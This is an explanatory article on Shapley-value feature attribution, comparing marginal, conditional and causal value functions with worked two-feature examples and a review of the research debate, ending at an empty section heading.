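# Causal Shapley values: feature attribution with a causal graph, and the problem of dividing interactions

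## What is a feature's Shapley value, and what does a causal graph add?

Causal Shapley values are a way to explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's model takes in an applicant's education, income and debts and returns an estimated chance of repayment. A feature attribution splits that number into an amount for each input, or feature. A very popular way to do this uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. Interest in the formula grew sharply after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built their SHAP method on it in 2017.

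The usual versions of the Shapley value don't account for which features cause which. For example, education affects income, so if the bank's model uses only income, an applicant might reasonably ask whether education deserves part of the credit. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have proposed versions that use a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to answer such questions.

### Sharing the proceeds of a game

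The formula comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what players can achieve in groups. A game has n players, and a coalition S is any subset of them, from the empty set ∅ to the full set N. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to each coalition. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a company where v(S) is the profit on a day when exactly the employees in S come to work. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

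That change depends on who is already there, so one has to average somehow. Shapley's device is to let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely, and to credit each player with the marginal contribution made on arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If P(π) stands for the players who come before i in the order π, the Shapley value of i is

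φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders π of [ v(P(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P(π)) ].

Many orders put the same set of players ahead of i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders before i, and the other n − |S| − 1 players in (n − |S| − 1)! orders afterwards. Grouping the orders in this way turns the average into a weighted sum over subsets:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

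Suppose a two-player game has v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 4 and v(12) = 10. If player 1 arrives first, they add 2 and player 2 adds 8. If player 2 arrives first, they add 4 and player 1 adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4 for player 1 and (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for player 2. The players make 2 and 4 on their own, and the formula splits the remaining 4, which game theorists call a dividend, equally between them.

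The subset weights start to matter with three players. In one of Shapley's examples, two people own a right glove each and a third owns a left glove. A matched pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. A right-glove owner adds a dollar only when joining the left-glove owner alone, and that coalition has weight 1!·1!/3! = 1/6. The left-glove owner adds a dollar to any nonempty coalition, and those weights sum to 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. So the left-glove owner gets about 67 cents and each right-glove owner about 17. Shapley pointed out that under competitive pricing, the right gloves would sell for nothing because there are too many of them. The Shapley value is therefore one of several standards of fair division, and choosing it requires a justification.

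### Four properties that single out the formula

The usual reason is a list of four properties, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give in roughly this form:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount there is to divide, so Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
- Linearity: the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each, so φᵢ(a·v + b·w) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w).
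- Null player: a player who never changes the value gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Symmetry: interchangeable players get equal shares. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

Only the Shapley formula satisfies all four axioms. Shapley needed just three, according to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Shapley's efficiency axiom required any group that accounts for all of a game's value to divide all of it among its members, so null players already get zero.

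However, the Shapley value is unique only if we require every axiom, so the argument from uniqueness is no stronger than the case for the least justified axiom. Consider a rule that always adds the players in the same order. Each player starts from the value that the previous one left, so the contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅) and the rule is efficient. It also satisfies linearity and the null-player property. In the two-player game, it would give the players 2 and 8, or 6 and 4, depending on the order it used. It fails only symmetry, because two interchangeable players can receive different amounts depending on their place in the order. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) likewise point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that dropping symmetry, additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums) or the null-player property allows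 other rules.

### From players to features

To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players. Let f be the model and x = (x1, …, xn) the case in question. With every feature present, v(N) is simply the prediction f(x). With none present, the common choice for v(∅) is the model's average prediction over the data, E[f(X)], and this is the baseline. Efficiency then becomes

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

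so the Shapley values account for the gap between this prediction and the average one.

The difficulty is in valuing coalitions that contain only some of the features. A model with half its inputs missing has no output, whereas a company with half its staff at home still makes some profit or loss. For example, if f multiplies x1 by x2 and we know only that x1 = 1, we can't compute f. As Chen and colleagues put it, machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default". v(S) is undefined until someone chooses what to put in place of the absent features.

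The choice of how to fill in absent features can change the attributions a good deal. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with absent features set to zero. If men are coded as 0, a male subject's gender receives an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1, and the coefficients are adjusted so that the model's predictions stay the same, his gender receives −10. The attribution changes because zero now stands for women.

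Averaging over many replacement values removes the arbitrary zero, but it requires a distribution to average over. Researchers disagree about whether that distribution should ignore the known features, condition on them, or follow from setting them. Every method that explains a model by removing features, Shapley-based or not, has to specify how to predict from a subset, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sets out. For Shapley-based methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge the value function to be often the most consequential modelling choice, and they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The four axioms determine how to divide a given value function v, but they don't help choose v because they hold equally well whether or not it is sensible.

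### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Predicting the effects of setting a feature requires some knowledge of what causes what. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow A → B means that A affects B directly, without going through another variable in the graph. The descendants of A are the variables that can be reached by following arrows forward from A. These graphs are usually acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

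A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and an exogenous noise term, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. The definition in *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) requires the noise terms to be independent of one another.

*Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. With the gas at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone instead sets the flame to 1 by other means, perhaps with kerosene and a match, we represent this by replacing the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leaving the other equations alone. The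 meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because setting a variable changes only its descendants.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator is the notation for intervening on a variable. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after replacing the equation for X with the constant x, whereas P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. The barometer reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to 0 does not change the pressure.

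All this assumes that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged. But Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) warn in *Causal Inference* that a treatment can also alter a patient's behaviour or the way a clinic records the outcome. In that case, replacing only one equation misdescribes what happened.

An example with two variables shows the difference in numbers. Let X1 be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X2 = 0.5·X1 + U, where U is independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 0.75. X2 then also has mean 0 and variance 1 (0.25 from X1 and 0.75 from U), and its covariance with X1 is 0.5.

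Observing X2 = 3 raises the expected value of X1 from 0 to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because a high X2 is partly a sign of a high X1. Setting X2 = 3 instead deletes the equation for X2 and leaves X1 unchanged, so the expected value of X1 stays at 0. By contrast, the expected value of X2 is 0.5 whether we observe X1 = 1 or set it.

These answers depend on the arrow from X1 to X2, which we cannot infer from the data. The same joint distribution could arise if X2 caused X1, or if a hidden variable Z caused both and neither affected the other.

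| Causal structure | Expected X2, observing X1 = 1 | Expected X2, setting X1 = 1 | Expected X1, observing X2 = 3 | Expected X1, setting X2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| X2 → X1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X1 ← Z → X2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The two "observing" columns are the same in every row, so no amount of further observation would tell the rows apart. With linear equations and normal noise, the distribution alone doesn't determine the causal direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists conditions under which it does, such as linear equations with non-normal noise, provided there are no hidden common causes. Otherwise the graph has to come from experiments, the order of events in time, or knowledge of the subject.

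### Confounders, colliders and identifiability

The hidden Z in the last row of the table is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so comparing participants with everyone else mixes the effect of the programme with the effect of motivation. Comparing people who are alike in motivation and other background factors avoids this.

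Holding more variables fixed is not always safer, because some of them may be colliders. A collider is a common effect, the C in A → C ← B, and learning its value can link two causes that were independent. On the gas grill, the flame is a collider. Suppose that gas level and igniter are independent. If a cook sees that there is no flame and then learns that someone pressed the igniter, the cook can infer that the gas is off. In general, knowing the middle variable blocks the association that runs through a chain (A → C → B) or a common cause (A ← C → B), whereas knowing a collider, or any descendant of one, opens a path that was closed.

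A quantity written with do() is identifiable if one can compute it from observational data and the causal graph alone. The best-known method uses the backdoor criterion, which requires a set of observed variables L that includes no descendant of A and blocks every path from A to Y that starts with an arrow into A. The effect of A on Y then follows from E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σ over l of P(L = l) · E[Y | A = a, L = l]. In the training example, this means estimating the outcome within each level of motivation and then averaging over the mix of levels in the whole population. This method always works if the graph is right, no common causes are hidden, and every value of A occurs at every level of L. In the graph X1 → X2, no arrow enters X1, so L can be empty, and setting X1 gives the same answer as observing it. A hidden common cause of A and Y can make the effect unidentifiable, in which case a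 larger sample does not help. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), covers the harder graphs, and Wang and colleagues report that an algorithm based on it can derive every interventional distribution that the graph makes identifiable. Assumptions beyond the graph, such as that a treatment affects everyone alike, sometimes make an effect identifiable when the graph alone does not.

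### Two small models

The pair X1 → X2 from above, with X2 = 0.5·X1 + U, is simple enough to compute every version of the Shapley value by hand. Consider a case where x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. X2 averages 0.5 when x1 = 1, so the noise U accounts for the other 2.5, a rare draw of nearly three standard deviations.

Model A is the linear model f = 2·x2. Its formula doesn't include x1, but X1 is a cause of X2, so part of the value x2 is due to X1. This follows a pattern that Heskes and colleagues use. The prediction is 6 and the average prediction is 0, so there is a difference of 6 to divide between the features.

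Model B is f = x1·x2. The prediction is 3, and the average prediction is E[X1·X2], which equals the covariance of 0.5 because both means are 0. That leaves 2.5 to divide between the features. The features interact non-additively in f itself. Raising x2 by one unit changes the output by x1, so the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other.

For both models v(∅) and v(12) are now settled. The choice of how to fill in an absent feature affects only v(1) and v(2).

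## Which values should replace the features left out?

Suppose the bank's model uses education and income, and we know only that an applicant has a doctorate. We could draw the missing income from all applicants, which gives marginal Shapley values, or only from applicants with doctorates, which gives conditional Shapley values. Researchers have argued about this choice since 2019, and the causal proposals are partly an attempt to resolve it.

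Let R be the set of features outside the coalition S. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where the features in S keep their actual values x_S and the features in R follow their ordinary joint distribution. To estimate it, one copies the values for R from randomly chosen rows of the data and averages the model's outputs. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

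which is the average output among cases that share the values x_S. If the features are independent, knowing S doesn't help to predict R, and the two functions agree.

In Model A (f = 2·x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3), v(2) is 6 under both marginal averaging and conditioning because the model ignores x1. But v(1) is 2 × 0 = 0 under marginal averaging, since X2 averages 0 overall, and 2 × 0.5 = 1 under conditioning, since X2 averages 0.5 when x1 = 1. The marginal Shapley values are therefore (0, 6). Under conditioning, x1 contributes 1 if it is added before x2 and 0 if it is added after, so averaging the two orders gives (0.5, 5.5).

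| Model and value function | v(1) | v(2) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, marginal | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, conditional | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| B, marginal | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| B, conditional | 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.75 | 3.25 |

In Model B (f = x1·x2), conditioning even gives x1 a negative share. Someone who knows that x2 = 3 expects x1 to be about 1.5 and the output to be 4.5. Learning that x1 is only 1 lowers the expected output to 3.

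The marginal version still keeps the correlations among the features it leaves out. Some methods instead draw every feature separately, which changes the total to be divided. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the product of two binary features that are always equal averages 0.5 if they are drawn together and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. In Model B, separate draws would lower the average prediction from 0.5 to 0, raising the total from 2.5 to 3.

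### Should an unused feature get credit?

Conditioning gave x1 a share of Model A, whose formula doesn't contain x1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake, and they illustrate it with an even simpler case. Two binary features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f = x1, so its average output is 1/2. Under conditioning, knowing x2 reveals x1, so v(2) = x1. Feature 2 adds x1 − 1/2 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, which gives

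φ₂ = ½·(x1 − ½) + ½·0 = x1/2 − 1/4.

φ₂ is 1/4 when x1 = 1 and −1/4 when x1 = 0, although the model never uses x2. With marginal averaging, v(2) stays at 1/2, so φ₂ = 0 and x1 receives all of x1 − 1/2.

The same thing happens with fitted models. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and the fitting procedure gave seven of them a coefficient of zero. Conditional Shapley values still assigned those seven some credit.

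This doesn't violate the null-player property, which concerns v rather than f. Feature 2 changes v when it is added first, so it isn't a null player in the game that conditioning defines. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a separate requirement, called Dummy, that a feature's attribution must be zero if changing the feature never changes the output of f. Marginal Shapley values satisfy Dummy, unlike conditional ones.

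Whether Dummy is a reasonable requirement depends on what v(S) should measure. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want v(S) to resemble the model's prediction when we know only the features in S. They point out that the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, x2 deserves credit because it predicts the output perfectly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that a model may depend on a sensitive feature that its designers excluded, through correlated features. Conditional values can reveal this in an audit, though so can a simpler analysis of the correlations.

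### Real features and the inputs to a program

Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument for marginal averaging. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the inputs to the program. Normally the two have the same values. The real features may affect each other in any way, but each input depends only on the corresponding real feature, and the output depends only on the inputs.

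Now suppose that a clerk at the bank types a different education level into the form. This cuts the arrow from the applicant's real education to the education input. The income field stays as it was, because there is no arrow from one input to another. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, and

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. To compute it, we need to know only that the inputs determine the output, not how education and income affect each other. However, the formula only describes the effect of editing entries on the form. If the applicant actually obtained more education, their income might rise too, and causal Shapley values are meant for questions about changes of that kind.

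Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning on the known features, but their algorithm, Kernel SHAP, approximates this by drawing the missing features from their marginal distribution. Aas and colleagues sought to improve the approximation by estimating the conditional distributions. Janzing and colleagues reply that Kernel SHAP was already computing the right quantity and that the definition was wrong.

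Both groups ran experiments, but I would not expect either set to persuade the other side, because each presupposes an answer.

Aas and colleagues treated the exact conditional Shapley values as correct. In a linear model with three normally distributed features, they found that Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues took a feature's true contribution in a linear model to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which equals the marginal Shapley value.

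### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal averaging has a serious problem of its own because it runs the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with features X1, X2 and an engineered feature, X3 = X1·X2. If x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, then x3 has to be 6. But to compute v(12), marginal averaging keeps x1 and x2 and takes X3 from other cases, where it might be −1. The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's output there can be almost arbitrary, yet it affects the explanation.

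The effect can be large. For the two binary features that are always equal, changing the model from f = x1 to f = x1 + 10·(x1 − x2) adds a term that is zero in every case that can occur, so both models make the same predictions. For x1 = x2 = 1, both return 1, which is 0.5 above average. The conditional values are (0.25, 0.25) for both models, but the marginal values change from (0.5, 0) to (5.5, −5), only because they also depend on the new model's output for impossible inputs where x1 and x2 differ.

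Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that whenever the features obey an exact constraint, one can use it to rewrite the model without changing any prediction on real data. Rewriting the model this way leaves conditional values the same but can change marginal values. For example, if the other features determine a person's sex, one can replace sex in the formula with a function of those features. The marginal value of sex is then zero, but the model treats everyone exactly as before.

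Kernel SHAP runs the model on unrealistic inputs, which makes it possible to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones, so that the explanations look fair. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), this can work even for a model that relies only on sensitive features, such as race, on real data.

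Frye and colleagues tested a milder version on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. The zero is defensible because the new network barely responds to the sex input itself, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether men and women get different predictions.

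Their other experiment is better evidence against marginal averaging, because the correct explanation is known independently of either formula. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden binary variable. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to those five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, and conditional values failed far less often. Mixing features from different points breaks the correlations the detector uses, so the marginal calculation itself creates outliers.

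*RelShap* (2026) removes some of the impossible inputs by filling in any feature that the known ones determine. Suppose that f = α·x1 + β·x2 and that X1 determines X2. If we know x1, we also use the correct x2. Compared with marginal averaging, this moves half of x2's share to x1. If we know only x2 and it doesn't determine x1, the method draws x1 from its marginal distribution, and some of the resulting pairs are still impossible.

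### What conditioning costs

Conditioning avoids impossible inputs, but it requires a conditional distribution for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. The data are also often too sparse to estimate these distributions directly. Suppose no other case shares any exact feature value with x, as is common with continuous measurements. Then only x itself matches x on any nonempty coalition S, so v(S) = f(x). Sundararajan and Najmi observe that every feature gets an equal share in this situation, whatever the model. One can average over similar cases instead, but the attributions then depend on how similar the cases must be. Aas and colleagues offer several alternatives, such as assuming that the features are jointly normal.

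Sundararajan and Najmi propose filling in absent features from a single reference case, the baseline, instead of from a distribution. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could be someone of the same age, so that age receives no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. But someone has to choose the baseline, and combining its values with those of the actual case can again produce unrealistic inputs.

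Perfect knowledge of the distributions would not remove every difficulty with conditioning. Kumar and colleagues show that the shares also depend on how many copies of a feature there are. Start with two features, A and B. Each arrives first in half of the orders, so

φ_A = ½·[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(AB) − v(B)].

Now add a feature C that always equals B. Knowing B, C or both amounts to the same thing, so v(B) = v(C) = v(BC) and v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC). But A now comes first in only a third of the orders. In the other two-thirds, B or C is already there, so

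φ_A = ⅓·[v(A) − v(∅)] + ⅔·[v(AB) − v(B)].

B's share changes from ½·[v(B) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(AB) − v(A)] to ⅓·[v(B) − v(∅)] + ⅙·[v(AB) − v(A)], because B adds nothing after C has been added. C gets the same share as B. In general, their combined share differs from B's original share.

For example, suppose Model A gets a copy of X1 as an extra input, which it also ignores. The conditional share of x2 falls from 5.5 to 5.33. x1 and its copy get 0.33 each, or 0.67 together, compared with 0.5 for x1 alone before. The marginal shares of x1 and x2 don't change, and the copy gets zero.

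This matters in practice because analysts often have some choice over which features to include. If B is a sensitive feature and C is an innocuous one perfectly correlated with it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different numbers. Chen, Janizek and colleagues saw a similar effect in a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, the other features became less important, even though the model doesn't use body mass index.

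If both features are players throughout, the conditional values for two functions add up to those for their sum, because conditional expectations are linear. Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional values are not linear in the model also depends on the choice of players. Their example explains one function with y as the only player, another with x as the only player, and the sum with both.

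### Does the right choice depend on the question?

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. Chen, Janizek and colleagues are more optimistic, recommending marginal values for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional values for those that are "true to the data", with an experiment supporting each.

The first experiment used a model trained to predict loan defaults. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, then set to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. This is expected because, for a linear score, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The test shows which inputs to edit, but a real applicant can't always change one feature without changing others.

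The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones, since they gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. But marginal values did about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. So even for a question about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the value function.

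*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) rejects this division of labour and argues that conditioning is unsound. With two features, conditional values are the average of two causal accounts. If X1 causes X2 and we credit the cause first, Model A gives (1, 5). If X2 causes X1, it gives (0, 6). The conditional values are the average, (0.5, 5.5), and Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once. But every two-player Shapley value is an average over two orders, so the arithmetic alone doesn't establish this. The objection succeeds if v(S) is supposed to be the effect of setting the features in S, but it doesn't apply to Aas and colleagues, who treat v(S) as a prediction from partial information.

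Marginal values don't necessarily have a causal meaning outside the program either. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Raising the sales input raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings. They prove that an input's average effect on the prediction can identify a direct cause in the world, but only under demanding conditions. These include that the model matches the true conditional probabilities, that the features include every direct cause of the outcome, and that no feature is an effect of the outcome.

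The disagreement persists in current work. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional version has "become standard". Yet Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, use the marginal version by default. Gnasso works on conditional values but considers the choice unsettled, since the two versions estimate different things. That seems right. Marginal values describe how the model responds to edited inputs, while conditional values describe how informative each feature is about the model's output. Neither describes what happens to the prediction when changing one feature in the real world also changes others.

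### Two meanings of "interventional"

The terminology makes it easy to miss this gap. In software, "interventional SHAP" usually means marginal Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey list the marginal value function as "Marginal (interventional)", and Chen, Janizek and colleagues write it with a do-operator. The name is accurate if intervening means editing the program's inputs, as it does in Janzing and colleagues' argument.

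But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" to mean drawing values for the absent features according to the causal structure of the data. The two meanings give different numbers even when the causal graph is just X1 → X2, because setting the real X1 changes X2, whereas editing the model's input x1 leaves x2 unchanged. So it is worth checking whether "interventional" Shapley values were calculated with a causal graph, because the standard software doesn't use one.

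## What changes when setting one feature also moves others?

With causal Shapley values, Heskes and colleagues count the knock-on effects of changing a real feature, such as the higher income that may follow a doctorate. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

To calculate v(S), we set the features in S to their actual values, let the features downstream of them respond, leave the others at their usual distribution, and average the model's output. The ordinary Shapley formula then turns v into a share for each feature. Only the definition of v is new, so the four axioms still hold.

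Unlike Janzing and colleagues, Heskes and colleagues choose not to separate the program's inputs from the real features. They do this because marginal values give no credit to a root cause that acts only through other features, as a genetic marker might, even if its effect is strong.

Suppose the graph is X1 → X2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. In Model A (f = 2·x2), the causal values equal the conditional ones, (0.5, 5.5), because setting x1 has the same effect on X2 as observing it, and x2 alone determines the output.

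In Model B (f = x1·x2), where conditioning gave x1 a share of −0.75, the two methods disagree. Setting x2 = 3, unlike observing it, leaves the average of X1 at 0, so v(2) = 3 × 0 = 0, while v(1) is still 0.5. With v(∅) = 0.5 and v(12) = 3,

φ₁ = ½·(0.5 − 0.5) + ½·(3 − 0) = 1.5

φ₂ = ½·(0 − 0.5) + ½·(3 − 0.5) = 1.

Causal values can violate the Dummy requirement by giving credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, but only if that feature affects one that the model does use. For the two binary features that are always equal, with the model f = x1, x2 gets the same credit as under conditional values if X2 causes X1. If X1 causes X2 or a hidden variable causes both, x2 gets zero, as it does under marginal values. Whether an unused feature deserves credit therefore depends on the causal relationships in the world, whereas people in the earlier debate tried to settle the question by choosing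 a formula.

The graph here covers only the features, not the actual outcome. If a model diagnoses flu from body temperature alone, causal Shapley values give temperature all the credit, although flu causes the fever. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) raises this kind of objection, that causal values can credit variables with no causal role in producing the target. The objection is a good one if we want to know why the patient has flu, but temperature is the right explanation for why the model predicted it.

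### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into two parts. Suppose that the features in S are already set, that feature i comes next, and that R now contains only the features still to come. Writing do(x_S) for do(X_S = x_S), the contribution of i is the sum of

direct effect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

indirect effect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)].

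For the direct effect, we enter the actual value x_i into the model but keep the distribution of the features in R as it was. For the indirect effect, we leave x_i in place and let the features in R respond to it. In the bank's case, the direct effect of a doctorate comes from changing the education entry while incomes stay as they were, and the indirect effect comes from the change in incomes that follows. The term E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)] is added in the direct effect and subtracted in the indirect effect, so the two effects sum to v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Averaging each effect over all orders splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

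For the graph X1 → X2, the two models give the following.

| Model and order | x1, direct | x1, indirect | x2, direct | x2, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, x1 first | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A, x2 first | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, average | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| B, x1 first | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B, x2 first | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B, average | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

In Model A, all the credit for x1 is indirect, as it should be for a feature the model ignores. x2 has no indirect effect in either model because it doesn't affect X1.

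Marginal values have no indirect part, since the distribution of the absent features never changes. It would be easy to conclude that the direct part of a causal value is just the marginal value, but in Model A the direct part for x2 is 5.5 and the marginal value is 6. For a linear model in which feature i has coefficient βᵢ, the direct effect is

βᵢ · (x_i − E[X_i | do(x_S)]),

so it depends on what was expected of feature i given the features already set. If x1 comes first, X2 already averages 0.5, and moving it to 3 adds 2 × 2.5 = 5. If x2 comes first, the same move starts from 0 and adds 6.

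The split between direct and indirect effects is less clear-cut when features interact in the model, as in Model B. If x1 comes first, its total contribution is zero, the sum of a direct effect of −0.5 and an indirect effect of 0.5. These values assume that we set the model's input to x1 = 1 before letting X2 respond. If we instead shift X2 to its new distribution first, while still drawing X1 separately from its usual one, and then set the input to x1 = 1, the indirect effect is −0.5 and the direct effect is 0.5. The total is zero either way, but the signs of the two effects depend on which order we adopt as a convention.

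### Four causal structures with the same data

To show how much depends on the arrow from X1 to X2, Heskes and colleagues compare four structures that all produce the same joint distribution of two features, for a model that uses only the second:

- X1 causes X2. X1 could be the season and X2 the temperature, in a model that predicts bike rentals.
- X2 causes X1. Now X2 is the season and X1 the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy.
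- A hidden variable Z causes both. X1 is obesity and X2 is sleep apnoea, a genetic predisposition leads to both, and the model predicts hours of sleep.
- X1 and X2 influence each other. Obesity worsens sleep apnoea and sleep apnoea worsens obesity.

The table applies their analysis to Model A and adds the causal values for Model B.

| Causal structure | A, marginal | A, conditional | A, causal | B, causal |
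|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 | (0, 6) | (0.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 5.5) | (1.5, 1) |
| X2 → X1 | (0, 6) | (0.5, 5.5) | (0, 6) | (−1, 3.5) |
| X1 ← Z → X2 | (0, 6) | (0.5, 5.5) | (0, 6) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| X1 ⇄ X2 | (0, 6) | (0.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 5.5) | (−0.75, 3.25) |

Model A uses only x2, so setting X1 matters only if it changes X2. It does in the first and last rows, where x1 gets half of the resulting effect of 1. In the other two rows, setting X1 does not change X2, but conditioning still gives x1 a share of 0.5 because x1 is informative about x2.

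Model B uses both features, so its causal Shapley values also depend on whether setting X2 changes X1, and they differ for every causal structure. The share of x1 ranges from −1 to 1.5, out of a total of 2.5. The marginal values match the causal values for a hidden common cause, and the conditional values match the causal values for mutual influence.

For the last row, Heskes and colleagues treat mutual influence as a process that has settled into equilibrium, and they further assume that setting one feature has the same effect on the other as observing it. This holds if, for example, the process keeps redrawing each feature from its distribution given the current value of the other, but it doesn't hold for every kind of feedback. Suppose that X1 = 0.27·X2 + U₁ and X2 = 0.27·X1 + U₂, where the noise terms are independent and have equal variance. With a suitable noise variance, these equations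 give the same joint distribution as before, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. But setting x1 = 1 replaces the first equation and raises the average of X2 only to 0.27. The causal values for Model A would then be about (0.27, 5.73), so knowing that the features influence each other isn't enough to determine their causal values.

Even when the graph is known, causal Shapley values can still depend on impossible inputs. Setting an effect cuts it off from its cause, so when X1 causes X2, setting x2 = 3 combines it with ordinary values of X1, however rarely they occur together. In the earlier example with two equal binary features, adding the term 10·(x1 − x2) to f = x1 doesn't change the output on real data, where the term is always zero. Under X1 → X2, however, it changes the causal values for x1 = x2 = 1 from (0.5, 0) to (3, −2.5). The marginal values change by twice as much, because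 marginal averaging creates impossible pairs whichever feature it sets, while causal averaging does so only when it sets x2.

### Working from a partial causal order

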